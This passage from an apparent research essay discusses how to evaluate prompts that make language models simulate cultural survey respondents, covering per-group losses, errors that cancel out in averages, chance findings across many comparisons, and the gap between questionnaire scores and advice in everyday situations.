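$$\Delta_g = \text{mean}_q\,\bigl[d_{\text{new}}(q,g) - d_{\text{old}}(q,g)\bigr],$$

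where $q$ covers only the questions that the model answered under both prompts. Groups with a positive value are the losers. The list should start with the largest losses and give each group's size, because a prompt that harms a small minority can still look excellent in a population average.

Groups need their own scores even when the country's score improves, because errors for different groups can cancel out. Suppose 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women agree with a statement, so 50 percent of the population agrees. The old prompt gives 45 percent for both groups. The new one gives 30 percent for men and 70 percent for women. It matches the national figure, but its error has grown from 15 to 30 points for men and from 5 to 30 for women, and it wrongly shows more women than men agreeing.

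Occhipinti and colleagues give a good template for this comparison. They scored how closely the model matched each group before and after adding that group's profile. They also repeated the test with a second, interview-style prompt, which helps show whether a loss is real or caused by the prompt's wording.

Other studies have found similar losses on the WVS. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, compared two open models with American respondents on more than 70,000 individual answers. Detailed personas did not clearly improve the match overall and often made it significantly worse. The match hardly changed on most questions, but it worsened disproportionately on a few questions and for underrepresented groups. Researchers should therefore list both the questions and the groups for which the match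 got worse.

Training can have the same effect. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, training improved every model's average match, but one Nigerian persona's score fell in every model family. With a Qwen model, it fell from 51.52 to 37.59. One persona is weak evidence about Nigerians in general, but the loss is unlikely to be an accident because it recurred across unrelated models.

When a study compares many groups, some will appear worse off by chance. Testing eight groups in each of 14 countries, for example, makes 112 comparisons. Even if the new prompt had no effect, about three groups would appear significantly worse off at the usual 95 percent level. The simplest safeguard is to split the questions into two halves, keeping related questions together, and focus on groups that do worse in both, since a loss in only one half may be due to chance.

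A public service that works in many countries could go back to the simpler prompt in countries where the new one scores worse. It should choose those countries using one set of questions and check the choice on another, or it will again select prompts that scored better by chance.

### From questionnaires to everyday situations

A prompt could pass all these tests and still fail when a user asks for advice. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* found that the anthropological template helped on some practical tasks and hurt on others. A more direct comparison is possible with Re3Culture, the dataset of questionnaires and everyday situations that Yao and colleagues collected in four Asian countries.

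In each country, more than 150 people filled in a short questionnaire on ten basic values and another on Hofstede's dimensions. They then chose situations they considered realistic, important and distinctive for their culture. For each situation, they ranked the values that mattered and wrote how to respond. They also separated their own view from what they believed their community expected, a distinction most surveys don't record.

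Yao and colleagues gave models the same material and compared direct answers, answers given in a cultural role, answers given in a demographic role, and answers from models with cultural training. Playing a role brought the answers closer to the participants' values on both the questionnaires and the open-ended situations. But even small random subsets of real participants represented their community better than the models did. The simulated people varied too little, and the models matched adults under 45 better than older ones. In Singapore, the models matched Chinese, Indian and Malay participants better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

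The simulations also came closer to what participants believed their community expected than to what they personally thought. A model may have learned the public version of a culture, which people describe when explaining it to others. Matching that version might help someone write a polite letter to a Korean company, but it is the wrong goal for predicting how Koreans would privately react to a product.

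Participants' own questionnaire answers only weakly predicted which values they put first in situations. For a given pair of values, the prediction was right about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Conformity ranked above self-direction in questions about law and justice (0.201 compared with 0.153), but self-direction was far ahead in questions about personal life choices (0.361 compared with 0.115).

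If people's own questionnaire answers are such a poor guide to what they prioritise in practice, a model that reproduces those answers perfectly may still give advice that doesn't suit them. The 53 percent probably understates the connection, because a language model mapped the participants' chosen values to the questionnaire's ten categories and will have made some errors. But the figure would have to be much higher before a good questionnaire score could replace a test on situations.

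The choice of situations also limits the results. Language models first removed candidates that seemed unlikely to show cultural differences, and participants kept only those they rated as culturally distinctive. The resulting set is useful for finding failures but exaggerates how much cultures differ in ordinary life. Yao and colleagues also don't claim that their participants exactly represent the national populations.

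A transfer test for a new prompt could use the same design. The researcher would choose the prompt that scores best on a survey, leave it unchanged, and compare it with the one-line prompt on situations from the same country. Scoring the value priorities as well as the recommended action would help, since people can reach the same answer for different reasons. In one example, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation. The first cared about accuracy and the second about social order, so they might disagree about a true report that caused unrest.

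### The anthropologists' objection

Some researchers think that no survey score can establish cultural understanding. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi and colleagues examine 20 tests of culture in language models and argue that most treat culture as a set of facts or fixed preferences. Anthropologists see culture as something people act out, argue about and change, depending on the situation. If a test treats the majority answer as correct, it counts disagreement as error. Allowing only one answer per country also leaves out minorities, migrants and cultures that cross borders.

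Their criticism extends to anthropological prompting, which three of the four had helped to propose. They write that such prompts show promise in controlled settings but retain "the flawed premise that culture can be distilled through survey data or prompt engineering". They recommend tests based on detailed situations that members of the community help write and check. These tests would record disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote.

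The objection applies most clearly to scores based on averages, such as a country's point on the cultural map. But researchers can use the individual answers in the WVS to study differences by region, class or religion, and can compare its repeated waves to see how opinions change. Much of the flattening happens when researchers reduce these data to one number. The WVS is not among the 20 tests that AlKhamissi and colleagues review. Many of those tests have weaknesses that a large survey avoids, such as relying on a few annotators or on material from Reddit.

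A survey's main advantage is that it reaches people whom an online study or a workshop would probably miss. It also includes enough people to measure how common a view is. Even a random sample of 150 participants would have a margin of error of eight percentage points, compared with about three for the Egyptian WVS sample. A discussion with people in Fayoum could reveal what "revolutionary action" means to them and which answers the survey left out, but not what share of Egyptians want such action. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that surveys allow large-scale comparisons of populations and models but lose nuance.

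The two approaches can be combined. Community members could write situations and possible responses, and a survey organisation could put these to a representative sample. To score well, the prompted model would have to reproduce both how many people call family very important and how they divide over a concrete decision, such as whether a daughter should take a job abroad when her parents need care.
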